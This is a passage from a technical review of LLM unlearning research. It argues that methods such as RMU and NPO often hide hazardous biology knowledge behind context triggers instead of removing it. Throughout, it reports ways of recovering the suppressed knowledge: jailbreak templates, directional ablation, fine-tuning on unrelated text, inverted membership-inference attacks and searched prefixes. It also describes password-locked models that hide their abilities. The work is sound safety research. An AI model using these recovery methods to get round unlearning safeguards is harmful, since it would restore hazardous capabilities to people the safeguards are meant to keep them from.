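In this test, the same detector can produce results that look like removal or like an ordinary refusal, depending on what it triggers. The gated redirection paper reports a variant on Llama-3.2-1B that keeps the gate but replaces the change in activations with an instruction to refuse. When the models had to forget 1% of TOFU's authors, the p-value was 0.77 with the original method and 0.003 with the refusal instruction.

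Gated redirection would also go undetected by some of the internal checks that worked on RMU. It preserves the length of the activations at the layer where it acts, so looking only for unusually long vectors there would not reveal it.

Jailbreaks don't reliably expose this suppression either. In a test on TOFU, the gate fired on 86% of questions about authors the model was meant to forget, 74% of those questions when researchers wrapped them in seven kinds of jailbreak template, and 1% of unrelated inputs. An unlearned model that withstands a set of jailbreaks may therefore just be suppressing the knowledge with a gate about as good as this one.

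One test did detect the suppression. Membership-inference attacks try to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, often from the probability the model assigns to it. Before unlearning, five such attacks almost perfectly separated the texts to be forgotten from texts the model had never seen, with an AUC of about 1. For a model that had never seen either group, the AUC should be about 0.5. With the gate active, the AUC fell to about 0.25 for four of the attacks, because the model now assigned lower probability to the forgotten texts than to unseen ones. An attacker who knows this can reverse the attack's predictions and get an AUC of about 0.75.

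An AUC below 0.5 shows that a model differs from one that never learned the material, but it doesn't prove suppression by itself. The same is true of the overshoot that Skow and colleagues saw in GradDiff.

### Models locked with a password

ECO and gated redirection keep the detector separate from the model, whereas RMU and NPO have to build any detector into the weights. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made models that are closer to the RMU and NPO case. They fine-tuned a model to give good answers when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The password releases the ability instead of suppressing it, so the ability must be in the weights.

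Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good answer often restored most of the performance. On MMLU, which is multiple-choice, this took a few hundred examples. They suggest that a multiple-choice answer carries less information than a long one and is easier to memorise.

The MMLU result helps in interpreting the NPO model that Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned, whose slow recovery could look like a sign that some knowledge was gone. But a password-locked model also needs a few hundred examples to recover its multiple-choice performance, and it has lost nothing. Slow recovery is therefore weak evidence of removal. (The comparison is rough: Greenblatt and colleagues trained on correct answers to MMLU questions, while Łucki and colleagues used harmless biology texts.)

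Training a model on one kind of problem also unlocked its ability to solve other kinds, including some that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked with a different password. Deeb and Roger's retraining test relies on the same effect, so it has some support from a case where the model was known to have the locked abilities.

A password-locked model always has the ability, so it can't help distinguish a recovered ability from a newly taught one. The newly taught case requires a model that never had the ability.

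### A model that never read the material

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained such models from scratch. Each has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. They had a language model extract technical terms from the WMDP biology papers, and their strong filter dropped every document containing at least two of these terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. They also trained a model of the same design on the unfiltered data.

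They found that the standard WMDP biology test is easy to game, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they made two harder versions. The first leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The second, a cloze test, measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

| Model | Multiple choice, harder version | Cloze test | MMLU |
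|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

The filtered model scores at chance on the cloze test but about ten points above chance on multiple choice. The higher score may come from relevant text that got past the filter, from general biology that helps the model rule out bad options, or from clues that remain in how the options are written. The cloze result favours explanations that depend on seeing the options together, although the cloze test is also harder for the unfiltered model.

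If a model with little or no hazardous knowledge gets 35% on a version of the benchmark without the easiest questions, an unlearned model that gets 25–30% on the full benchmark is doing worse than a lack of knowledge alone would explain. It seems to have lost both the knowledge and the ability to compare the options, as one would expect if a trigger disrupted its processing of the whole question.

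Zephyr-7B is a different model, so its scores aren't directly comparable with these. But O'Brien and colleagues found a small difference of the same kind within their own family of models. They took the unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, which trains a model's activations on hazardous text to be at right angles to the original ones. The circuit-broken model scored slightly lower than the filtered one on multiple choice and slightly higher on the cloze test.

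### What further training brings back

Fine-tuning separated the filtered and circuit-broken models much more clearly. When O'Brien and colleagues trained both on ordinary Wikipedia text, the circuit-broken model quickly regained its score on the hazardous questions, while the filtered model's score didn't change. Wikipedia text evidently doesn't teach a model enough to answer these questions, so the circuit-broken model must have had the knowledge already.

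This supports Łucki and colleagues' decision to count recovery through nearly unrelated training data as a failure of unlearning. It also helps in interpreting the NPO model whose forgetting disappeared after Cheng and Amiri trained it on Wikipedia text. It is a weaker check on the experiment that used ten harmless biology samples, because biology texts might help a filtered model more than Wikipedia articles do.

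O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models directly on the WMDP biology papers, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as the circuit-broken ones. A rising score in this test can reflect new learning, but the large difference in speed is still informative.

O'Brien and colleagues used 32 questions to find a change to a model's activations that would make it answer correctly, and then applied the change to other questions. This attack worked surprisingly well on the filtered models in the multiple-choice test, but not in the cloze test. They suspect that it taught the models a general strategy for answering multiple-choice questions.

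An edit to a model's activations can raise its multiple-choice score even when the model doesn't have the knowledge. This is a problem for any recovery method that uses correct answers to search for edits. It is less of a problem for the directional ablation that Łucki and colleagues used on RMU, because they calculated the directions from differences in activations and the score returned almost exactly to the original model's. If the edit had only induced a general test-taking strategy, there would be no reason for the scores to match so closely. The ablation would still be worth repeating with a cloze test, and on a filtered model that had gone through RMU.

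### Giving the model the answer

O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help write 1,000 more questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, but circuit-broken models often couldn't use it, even though it contained the answer.

The filtered models confirm that missing knowledge doesn't cause the similar failure that Peng and colleagues found in unlearned models.

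O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to the filtered models. These models, too, had trouble answering when the abstract was in the prompt. This is close to the earlier hypothetical of a model that had never been trained on virology before RMU. Training can evidently teach a model to disrupt its processing of a subject even when it has little hazardous knowledge to suppress.

### How good a comparison is the filtered model?

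A filtered model differs from the unfiltered model in more than the one missing subject. The filter dropped everything with two blocked terms, including a good deal of harmless biology, and O'Brien and colleagues replaced the lost tokens by repeating some of the remaining text. These changes affect the whole course of training. The filtered model might relearn virology slowly in part because it also missed related material that would have helped.

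The models are also weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the unfiltered model reached about 50% on the standard WMDP biology test, and they didn't train any of the models to follow instructions. The results could differ in a model that knows far more biology. Still, the unfiltered, filtered and circuit-broken models share a design and had the same amount of initial training, which makes them much better controls than models from different developers.

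Ling and colleagues used the filtered model to judge their unlearning method, RA². They put a WMDP example before each of 3,000 harmless MMLU questions and compared the probabilities that different models gave to the answers. The filtered and unfiltered models should behave similarly on this test, because nothing in their training should make them fail harmless questions. Ling and colleagues report that RA² came closer to these two models than the other unlearning methods did.

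The evidence is a t-SNE plot, which shows high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Such plots are good at keeping near neighbours together, but the distances between separate groups can be misleading, and Ling and colleagues don't report the distances in the original data. An average difference in answer probabilities would have been more convincing.

Even a precise version of this comparison would measure only false alarms. A model that had unlearned nothing would do very well on it, since one of the two reference models is unfiltered. To show that RA² behaves like a filtered model with respect to removal, Ling and colleagues would need to compare the two on hazardous questions after further training.

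### The same behaviour in old and new weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, avoided the problem that a filtered model has a different training history. They made two models behave alike and varied only their starting weights.

In their language experiment, the material to forget was Korean:

1. They trained a small model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean.
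2. They trained a second model, the oracle, on the English alone.
3. They trained the first model to match the oracle's output probabilities on both English and Korean text, until hardly any difference remained.
4. They trained a new model with random weights to match the oracle in the same way.
5. They trained all three on Korean for 500 steps and compared how fast they learned.

The model that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the new model learned it at about the same speed as the oracle. Lee and colleagues got the same pattern when the goal was to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

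This is probably the clearest evidence that matching a retrained model's behaviour doesn't guarantee that the knowledge has been removed. The model imitated the retrained one almost perfectly, but the old weights still contained something that helped with Korean.

Lee and colleagues then replaced the oracle with models unlearned with GradDiff, RMU or MaxEnt (which trains a model to spread its probabilities evenly on forget texts). They trained a new, randomly initialized model to imitate each one. The new models relearned the forgotten material more slowly than the unlearned models they imitated, and in some cases about as slowly as the oracle. This is what one would expect if the unlearned models still had the knowledge in their weights but mostly did not show it in their outputs.

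The improvement was smallest for RMU on arithmetic. That RMU model had kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for MaxEnt, and still got 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems right, compared with 1.3% for MaxEnt. Lee and colleagues suggest that a worse starting model gives a worse copy.

UNDO takes less computation than training a new model from scratch. It shrinks the unlearned model's weights, adds random noise, and then trains the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one. The amount of damage is adjustable, and more damage makes the model more robust to relearning but takes more computation to repair. At its strongest setting on the language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. This fits the idea that relearning is fast because of what remains in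 the old weights.

But fast relearning doesn't show what remains. A model that once knew Korean may have kept the vocabulary and grammar, or only some general features that make Korean easier to learn. Likewise, a model might have lost specific facts about virology but kept enough of the surrounding concepts to relearn them quickly. Deeb and Roger's test addresses this better because it retrains a model on some facts and tests it on others. Lee and colleagues also found that UNDO makes unlearning more robust on WMDP, which is closer to hazardous knowledge than broad skills like Korean or multiplication are.

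## Why the training objective produces a trigger: theory and small models

A model can do well on both RMU's forget loss and its retain loss without losing any facts, by detecting hazardous text and disturbing its activations only on that text.

Losing facts wouldn't lower this loss. If someone deleted every virology fact from Zephyr-7B without changing how it processes virology papers, its activations at layer 7 would still be far from c·u. The loss depends only on activations at layer 7, so its gradient is zero for every weight above that layer.

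NPO's loss, by contrast, falls when forget texts become less probable. A model that had lost the facts would assign those texts somewhat lower probability, so erasing the facts is one way to lower the loss. A model can also lower it by detecting the subject and disrupting the output.

### The best response to each context

A short calculation shows what a perfect solution to RMU's loss looks like. Take a context x, meaning a token together with the words before it. Let p_f be how often x occurs among the forget tokens and p_r how often it occurs among the retain tokens. If a is the original activation and a′ the new one, x contributes

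p_f·||a′ − c·u||² + α·p_r·||a′ − a||²

to the total loss. The minimum is at a′ = a + t(c·u − a), where t = p_f / (p_f + α·p_r). In other words, the best response moves the activation a fraction t of the way to the target, and t is the output of a classifier that separates forget texts from retain texts.

If the model used only the current word and α were 1,200, as in Zephyr-7B, t would be below 0.1% for a word like "the", which is about equally common in both sets. For a word 100 times as common in the forget set, t would be about 8%, rising to 50% at 1,200 times and 91% at 12,000 times. A real model also uses the surrounding words, and a few hundred training steps won't reach the exact minimum. Still, the calculation suggests that triggers vary in strength, which might be why "bacteria" let the RMU model begin a sensible answer.

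If a context occurs in neither set, p_f and p_r are both zero and t is undefined. An anatomy question with "SARS-CoV-2" as a wrong option is probably such a context. The loss doesn't determine what the model does in these contexts, so the model's behavior depends on which features the detector happened to learn.

The calculation doesn't require those features to be words, and a detector that responded to the meaning of whole passages would reach the same loss. Words are a plausible shortcut because Wikipedia articles rarely mention virulence factors, so a few rare terms separate the two sets well. The choice of layer probably matters too. Huu-Tien and colleagues, in their earlier paper on steering, measured how much noise at one layer changes the output of later ones, and found that the effect shrinks with depth. Early layers therefore need only a small c, but they also deal mostly with spelling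 and individual words.

### Reusing neurons that already respond to the subject

The first study to ablate a single direction in an RMU model suggested that neurons which fire on virology text now write the disturbance. This could also explain how training builds the detector. RMU changes what neurons write but not what makes them fire, so it can't create a new detector in the lowest layer it trains. It has to use neurons there that already fire on hazardous text.

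Suppose one of these neurons fires with strength 3 at "virulence". The neuron's output vector is multiplied by its firing strength, so adding 2u to that vector adds 6u to the residual stream, nearly the target length of 6.5. The edit does nothing on text where the neuron doesn't fire, so the retain loss stays the same. One small change to the weights can disrupt every passage that activates the neuron, whereas erasing the facts in those passages might take many separate changes.

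This is an attractive explanation, but nobody has yet shown that these particular neurons produce the disturbance.

### Unlearning as a backdoor

In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, then produces the output the attacker wants. In their work on random perturbations, Huu-Tien and colleagues describe unlearning in the same terms. An ordinary attack uses one function to insert the trigger into a training example and another to replace the correct label. In unlearning, the first function does nothing because the forget texts already contain the trigger words. For RMU, the second function replaces the original activation with c·u. The retain set serves as the clean data.

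The backdoor description restates RMU's loss exactly and correctly predicts false alarms, but under it, every token in the forget set counts as a trigger, including "the". The classifier calculation is more specific, because in it a word's strength as a trigger depends on how much more common the word is in the forget set. Neither the backdoor description nor the false alarms it predicts can establish that knowledge remains.

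The paper extends the idea to NPO and similar methods with a second argument. It adds a small random vector, with mean zero and variance μ in every direction, to a forget text's activation z. To second order, the expected loss on the text becomes ℓ(z) + (μ/2)·Tr(H), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and Tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal entries. If the loss curves upward around z, Tr(H) is positive and the noise raises the loss. Huu-Tien and colleagues conclude that preference-based methods, which raise the loss directly, in effect add noise to the activations.

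That doesn't follow, because many changes besides noise can raise the loss, including the erasure of facts. The paper does offer some evidence that layer 8 became less sensitive to added noise in both RMU-type and preference-based models. However, its settings confine training to layers 5 to 7, apparently for every method, so it isn't surprising that they all show the change at layer 8.

### Theorem 1 and the size of the disturbance

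Huu-Tien and colleagues also derive how a forget word affects the answer to a harmless question. Let z be the activation for the ordinary question and z + ε the activation once the question contains the word. They assume that ε is small and follows a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance η·I, so its variance is η in every direction.

Their Theorem 1 states that the change in the model's output, Δ, is then normal with mean zero and covariance η·JᵀJ. J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each entry of z. The proof takes two steps:

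1. For a small ε, the output changes by approximately Jᵀε.
2. A linear function of a normal variable is also normal, and here its covariance is Jᵀ(η·I)J = η·JᵀJ.

Suppose η is 0.01 and two outputs each depend on a single entry of z, with slopes of 2 and 0.5. Their variances are 0.04 and 0.0025, so they typically move by 0.2 and 0.05. A larger η makes the outputs more erratic, and the paper infers that a larger c should cause more false alarms. The experimental results are consistent with this, but c does not appear in the theorem, so the paper needs the extra assumption that a larger c increases η.

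The mathematics is correct, but the noise assumption fits RMU badly. When a trigger fires, RMU pushes the activation towards the same vector every time, so the average shift isn't zero. The shift is also large, since c is 6.5 and activations at layer 7 are normally shorter than that. Random noise of length 6.5, spread evenly over Zephyr-7B's 4,096 dimensions, would typically have a component of about 0.1 along u. RMU's target vector has a component of 6.5, which is 64 times as large. A straight-line approximation may be poor for a shift of that size.

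To check the assumption, Huu-Tien and colleagues measured the shifts at layer 7 on altered MMLU questions. They plotted the shifts along the two directions of greatest variation, and the distribution looked roughly normal and centred near zero. However, the plot shows only two of 4,096 directions. Standard principal component analysis also subtracts the average before finding the directions, which would centre the plot at zero even if all the shifts had a large part in common. The assumption may describe questions where the inserted word barely affects the model, but the questions that most need explaining are those where it has a larger effect.

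### The earlier analysis of steering

The steering paper from the same group assumes, more realistically, that each token's activation on hazardous text is c·u plus a small, normally distributed error. The logits are then approximately normal around W·g(c·u), where g is the layers above and W is the matrix that turns their output into logits. The paper makes this approximation around the steered activation, so the shift from the original activation can be large.

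The centre W·g(c·u) doesn't depend on the question. A perfectly steered model should therefore favour the same answer letter almost every time, and would score about 25% if the correct letters were evenly spread. This gives a simple check on how completely a model has been steered.

Ablation restored Zephyr-7B's full biology score, though, so the error that the paper treats as random must contain most of the information about the question, even if it is small compared with c·u.

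### What a low forget loss guarantees

Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, proved a result that might seem to favour removal. They measure how much a model's activations reveal about the next token with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). With suitable settings, HSIC is zero exactly when the two are statistically independent. For a batch of forget texts, they show that

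HSIC ≤ L²·d·p_max·(RMU's forget loss).

Here d is the number of dimensions, p_max is the most common token's share of the batch, and L limits how quickly the similarity measure inside HSIC can change with the activations. The forget loss in this formula is averaged over both dimensions and tokens.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows why. The forget tokens (1, 2) and (3, −1) had losses of 61 and 90 against the target (6, 8), an average of 75.5. Of this, 72.25 is the squared distance from the tokens' mean, (2, 0.5), to the target, and 3.25 is their spread around that mean. If the loss falls to zero, the spread does too. Every forget token then has the same activation, so the activation carries no information about what comes next.

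A second theorem shows that the share of forget tokens the model predicts correctly can exceed a guessing baseline by at most C·√HSIC, where C depends on how complicated the predictions are as a function of the activations. Together, the two theorems show that a low enough forget loss prevents the model from reciting the forget texts, as long as C does not grow too large. However, both theorems concern final-layer activations, while RMU normally acts at an early layer. The bound is also weak when the forget loss is large.

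HSIC depends on the texts it is measured on as well as the weights. If the original model were given a detector that sends every forget text to c·u, HSIC on the forget set would be zero, but all the original weights would still be there. If someone then asked about the same facts in words the detector misses, the model would compute its original activations and could answer. Low HSIC on the forget set is therefore compatible with context-triggered suppression. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal also uses independence, but it requires the weights to be independent of the fact, which covers every possible prompt.

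Another experiment by Shkabrii and colleagues complicates the idea of a word-based shortcut. They taught a small Llama model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then used RMU to try to make it forget the occupations of 256 of them while keeping their majors. A detector for words like "occupation" could have separated the two kinds of question. But accuracy on the majors fell from 99% to 19%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing, and tuning RMU's settings didn't fix this. The people's names may have become triggers, or training may have damaged the facts about their majors. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, but the result does show that RMU doesn't always find an easy distinction that its loss would reward.

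### A small network that hides a feature

Language models are too complicated for anyone to follow a single fact through all the weights, so Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) used a network small enough to do this in *Hidden, Not Deleted*. The network is an autoencoder whose input has 16 features, each present 10% of the time. An encoder compresses the features into four numbers, and a decoder tries to reconstruct all 16 from those. Each output has a bias, a constant that the network adds before it replaces negative values with zero.

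Because 16 features share four numbers, they interfere with each other. Samanta and colleagues made this especially clear for two features, A and B, by giving them exactly opposite directions. They trained the network to reconstruct its input, then added a penalty on B's output and trained it for another 5,000 steps with the encoder fixed. These are averages over 30 networks, using B's output to detect B:

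| State of the network | AUC for detecting B |
|---|---|
| Before suppression | 0.853 |
| After suppression | 0.504 |
| B's old bias restored | 0.820 |
| B's old output weights restored, but not its bias | 0.557 |
| Both restored | 0.853 |
| Encoder also trained during suppression, B's old bias restored | 0.501 |

With the encoder fixed, restoring just the bias, a single number, brings back nearly all the detection. Suppose B's score before adding the bias is 0.5 when B is present and 0.1 when it is absent. A bias of −0.6 makes both scores negative, so the network outputs zero either way. With a bias of zero, the difference reappears. A single constant can't contain the information needed to recognise B, so that information must have survived in the other weights.

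An edit can increase B's output without making that output a reliable sign that B is present. In a larger set of 100 networks, Samanta and colleagues replaced B's negative scores with their absolute values. B's output rose, but the AUC was only 0.159, because the output was often higher when B was absent. Similarly, an edit to a language model can restore fluent text without restoring correct answers.

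The last row of the table looks more like removal. When the encoder could change as fast as the decoder, the length of B's direction in the encoder fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and a linear probe detected B barely better than chance. But a more flexible probe still reached an AUC of 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression, so B's signal hadn't disappeared. It had become very weak, though, since adding a little noise to the four numbers reduced the AUC to 0.502.

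### What weakened the hidden feature

B's direction shrank mainly because of training on the other 15 outputs, not because of the penalty on B. Samanta and colleagues started from the suppressed networks, unfroze the encoder, and trained only those 15 outputs. This shrank B's direction from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they kept B out of the inputs during this training, its direction stayed at exactly 0.2. Training only B's own output reduced it just to 0.176.

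They argue that once training no longer rewards the network for reporting B, B's signal only interferes with the other features. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that it adds (σ²/n)·vᵀHv to the error on the other outputs, where v is B's direction in the encoder, σ² is the variance of B, n is the number of features, and the matrix H measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Shrinking v reduces this error, so training on the retained features gradually erases B.

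RMU probably creates much less of this pressure. Its retain loss rewards the model for keeping its original activations, including any interference they contain. Its retain set is also mostly free of hazardous biology, which makes it closer to the experiment where B never appeared. The autoencoder is only an analogy, and it lacks the trigger that defines context-triggered suppression, since it suppresses B in every input. A closer model would output B normally and suppress it only when a third feature was present.

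### Which weights training can change

The autoencoder results suggest that recovery depends on which weights were free to change. If training does not change the weights that compute a feature, the feature is necessarily preserved, and a small repair to the output may recover it. In a version of the autoencoder with a trainable layer between the encoder and the output, restoring B's bias raised the AUC only from 0.509 to 0.538, even though the encoder was fixed.

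Results for NPO in language models fit this pattern. Łucki and colleagues' NPO model, whose training wasn't confined to a few layers, recovered only to 45.1% on WMDP biology after directional ablation. Huu-Tien and colleagues applied the same kind of ablation to NPO models trained only in layers 5 to 7. The score rose from 28.8% to 62.4% with the KL retain loss and from 27.0% to 61.0% with the MSE loss, close to the original model's 64.5%. Ablating directions estimated from cybersecurity texts also raised the biology scores, to 55.5% and 60.5%, so the ablation can't have worked by supplying biology facts.

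This is good evidence that NPO can suppress knowledge without removing it, at least when it trains only a few layers. It is weaker evidence that training more layers removes knowledge, because the two studies used different forget texts and settings, and the autoencoder shows that a repair can fail while some information remains. A better test would run NPO on three layers and on all layers, using the same data and settings, and compare how much knowledge each model recovers.

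## Training changes meant to prevent a trigger

If the trigger comes from surface features of the forget set, such as rare words or repeated phrases, changing the forget set or the loss should change the trigger. Several groups have made such changes. Most wanted a better unlearning method, but their results also help test the mechanism.

### A few texts, or only the keywords

In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that unlearning with small subsets of the forget set worked surprisingly well, even when they picked the subset at random. (A coreset is a small part of a dataset that can replace the whole.) They saw this effect with both RMU and NPO, on WMDP and on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter books.

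This result is hard to reconcile with removing facts one by one. A random handful of virology papers leaves out most of the facts that the WMDP questions test, but probably contains much of the field's common vocabulary, which is enough to train a detector. Pal and colleagues also found that keywords extracted from the forget set, which state no facts, account for much of the unlearning by themselves. Still, training on a few papers might damage weights that many virology facts share, so the result doesn't rule out that the facts were removed.

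*RepSelect* (2026) takes the opposite approach and tries to build a forget set containing little except the facts. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 short sentences for each WMDP question, paraphrasing the tested fact without extra text. The final set has only three sentences per question, because using more made unlearning worse. It also leaves out questions with long answers, because most words in those answers are harmless. This gives a detector less incidental vocabulary to learn from, although the sentences still have to name the pathogens.

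### Suppressing the template instead of the fact

Repeated sentence forms can matter as much as vocabulary. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied a Llama-2-7B chat model that had learned TOFU's invented authors and then unlearned ten of them. They focused on questions that give an author's birthplace and date of birth and ask for the full name. Most of the answers use the same template, "The full name of the author is", followed by the name.

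They divided the model's average loss on the template words by its average loss on the names. If the loss were 6 on template words and 2 on names, for example, the ratio would be 3. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so training was reducing the probability of the template words faster than that of the names.

They then put the template into the prompt, leaving the model to supply only the name, and it gave the right one in about 90% of cases. The success rates in these experiments are nearly all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten questions, but the result is still striking because the template doesn't contain the name. The suppression also works differently from RMU's. In the RMU model, everything after "virulence" is disturbed, while this model seems to have trouble starting the sentence but can finish it when the prompt supplies the beginning.

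Fine-tuning gave similar results. After gradient ascent, Yoon and colleagues trained the model on name questions about other authors, and it recovered 80% of the forgotten names within 23 steps. Training on other facts about the same authors recovered none.

They also tried this on real biology, using gradient ascent to make Zephyr-7B unlearn WMDP texts that included a review of two enzymes. They then fine-tuned it on sentences from the review with the key terms replaced by nonsense, so that an enzyme motif became "basilican" and a zinc ion became "baroque". After about 24 steps, the model answered questions about the enzymes almost as well as the original. They asked only a handful of questions, but the nonsense text can't have taught the model the answers.

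One remedy is to have GPT-4o paraphrase the questions in many forms before unlearning. The loss ratio then settled near 1. When given the template, the model produced 30% of the names after 25 unlearning steps and none after that. Fine-tuning on name questions no longer restored the names after 50 steps.

That last test favours the remedy, though. Yoon and colleagues argue that fine-tuning restores forgotten answers when the fine-tuning texts resemble the forget set. Paraphrasing the forget set roughly halved its similarity to the fine-tuning questions (from 0.45 to 0.22, where identical texts score 1), which they left unchanged. A fairer test would fine-tune on paraphrased questions about other authors. TOFU's facts may also be easier to remove than facts learned in the original training, as Deeb and Roger warned.

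*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by changing the loss. The method sorts the tokens in each forget text by the probability the original model assigns them. At the least probable positions, which tend to hold names, dates and technical terms, it trains the model away from the correct token. Elsewhere it trains the model to keep its original probabilities, which preserves stock phrases without a retain set.

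### Adding noise to the retain set

Random noise augmentation (RNA), from Huu-Tien and colleagues, aims directly at false alarms. It leaves the forget loss alone and changes the targets in the retain loss:

1. Draw a random vector δ whose entries have mean zero and variance ν.
2. Run a retain text through the frozen original model and add δ to the activations at layer 7.
3. For RMU-type methods, use these noisy activations as the retain target. For preference-based methods, let the noise pass through the remaining layers and use the resulting output probabilities.
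4. Train as usual, with fresh noise for each retain text.

This training is meant to make a model react less when a forget-set word appears in a harmless question. Huu-Tien and colleagues tested RNA on MMLU questions with one option replaced by a virus name, and they report the recovery rate, the share of lost accuracy that RNA restores. With NPO and a KL retain loss, RNA raised accuracy from 29.4% to 48.0%, compared with 59.8% for the original model, so the recovery rate is 18.6/30.4, or 61%.

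| Method | Swapped MMLU with RNA | Recovery rate | Change in WMDP score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.3% | 34.2% | +1.6 |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.6% | 81.7% | +1.4 |
| RSV | 56.4% | 83.2% | +1.2 |
| NPO + KL | 48.0% | 60.9% | +0.5 |
| NPO + MSE | 46.3% | 18.5% | +2.6 |
| DPO + KL | 47.1% | 32.9% | +1.1 |
| DPO + MSE | 56.0% | 91.4% | +3.3 |
| SimNPO + KL | 41.9% | 32.3% | +0.8 |
| SimNPO + MSE | 52.5% | 74.2% | +1.6 |

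The average is 66.3% for the RMU-type methods and 51.7% for the preference-based ones, but these averages aren't very informative because the individual rates vary so much. RNA also raised the WMDP score every time, which means slightly weaker unlearning, and a model that has barely unlearned has few false alarms. For example, when Huu-Tien and colleagues used dropout (randomly zeroing activations during training) with NPO and the MSE loss, the model scored 58.7% on the swapped questions, but its WMDP score was 51.9%. RNA's increases in the WMDP score are too small to explain most of its gains. With SimNPO and the KL loss, however, ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights, did better than RNA (45.4%).

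It's not obvious why the noise helps RMU, because adding zero-mean noise to the target of a squared-distance loss adds a constant to the expected loss and doesn't move its minimum. For example, if the target for one activation is 2 and the noise makes it 1 half the time and 3 the other half, the value with the smallest average squared error is still 2. For RMU, the noise can therefore only change the path that training takes. Preference-based methods are different because the later layers can turn zero-mean noise into a shift in the average output.

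### Theorem 2

Huu-Tien and colleagues offer a theoretical guarantee for RNA. As in their Theorem 1, a forget-set word in a harmless question shifts the activation by ε, with variance η in every direction. The word changes the loss by about gᵀε, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. They assume that the RNA model's activations equal the unlearned model's plus fresh noise, δ₁ for the question with the word and δ₂ for the question without it. The change in the RNA model's loss is then about gᵀε + g′ᵀδ₁ − gᵀδ₂, where g′ is the gradient for the question with the word.

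They say the RNA model rejects the word's effect if its change in loss is zero or has the opposite sign to the unlearned model's. This requires (g′ᵀδ₁ − gᵀδ₂)/(gᵀε) to be −1 or less. Both parts of the fraction are normal with mean zero, so the fraction follows a Cauchy distribution, and the theorem gives the probability of rejection as

1/2 − (1/π)·arctan[√(η/ν) / (1 + ‖g′‖/‖g‖)].

With equal noise scales (η = ν) and equal gradient norms, the bracket is 1/2. Its arctangent is about 0.464, and dividing by π gives 0.148, so the probability is about 0.35. Increasing ν brings the probability closer to 0.5 but never above it.

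The proof seems to contain a mistake. The variances of independent variables add, so the spread of the top part should be √ν·√(‖g′‖² + ‖g‖²), but the proof uses the larger value √ν·(‖g′‖ + ‖g‖). After correction, the same example gives about 0.30 instead of 0.35, and the upper bound stays at 0.5.

The bound is a bigger problem for the guarantee. The paper introduces the theorem by saying that rejection happens with high probability, but the bound is only 0.5. A probability near 0.5 means that the noise outweighs the word's effect and raises or lowers the loss at random, which does little to help someone asking an anatomy question. The theorem also puts the noise in the finished model, whereas RNA adds it only during training. The accuracy table is better evidence for RNA than the theorem.

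### Fewer false alarms with the knowledge still there

Fewer false alarms can just mean that the detector is more precise. Huu-Tien and colleagues write that RNA "does not truly erase knowledge" and that it blurs the boundary around the forget-set words. Their recovery tests support this. Directional ablation raised the biology score to 59.4% for RMU with RNA and 64.0% for RMU alone, while the original model scored 64.5%. Searched prefixes, which test for misses, raised the score to 42.8% for RMU with RNA but only 30.9% for RMU alone. The order was reversed for Adaptive RMU, so RNA has no consistent effect on misses.

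RNA models also relearned faster from the forget texts, and generally regained more of their WMDP score when fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget texts alone brought back biology scores too, a result that applies to unlearning more widely. Those texts don't teach biology, so the fine-tuning must have undone some suppression that the two subjects share.

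### Sending forget activations to ordinary places

RMU pushes activations on hazardous text to a random place that later layers have never had to handle. Ling and colleagues designed RA² (retain-anchored attraction) to move them somewhere more ordinary:

1. Collect layer-7 activations from retain texts and choose 5,000 that are spread widely apart. These are the anchors, which training keeps updating from new retain texts.
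2. For each forget token, find the three anchors whose directions are closest to its activation, and give the closer ones more weight.
3. Train the activation to point towards them. The loss is the weighted average of 1 minus the cosine similarity.
4. At layer 8, train the activations on retain texts to stay close to the original model's.

If three anchors have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.17. Different tokens usually have different anchors, so RA², unlike RMU, has no single target vector.

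On Zephyr-7B, RA² scored 56.9% on MMLU questions with a swapped option and 42.2% when a WMDP example came first, compared with 52.6% and 29.5% for RMU. Its gains on Qwen3-8B are less clear. RA² scored 50.6% after a WMDP example and RMU scored 44.5%, but RA² had also kept much more of its ordinary MMLU score. Relative to each model's ordinary score, the example lowered RA²'s result by 16 points and RMU's by 13. So on Qwen3-8B, RA² mostly avoided general damage but didn't reduce the drop caused by a WMDP example.

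The most informative experiment reverses the direction of the forget loss, so that training pushes activations away from the anchors:

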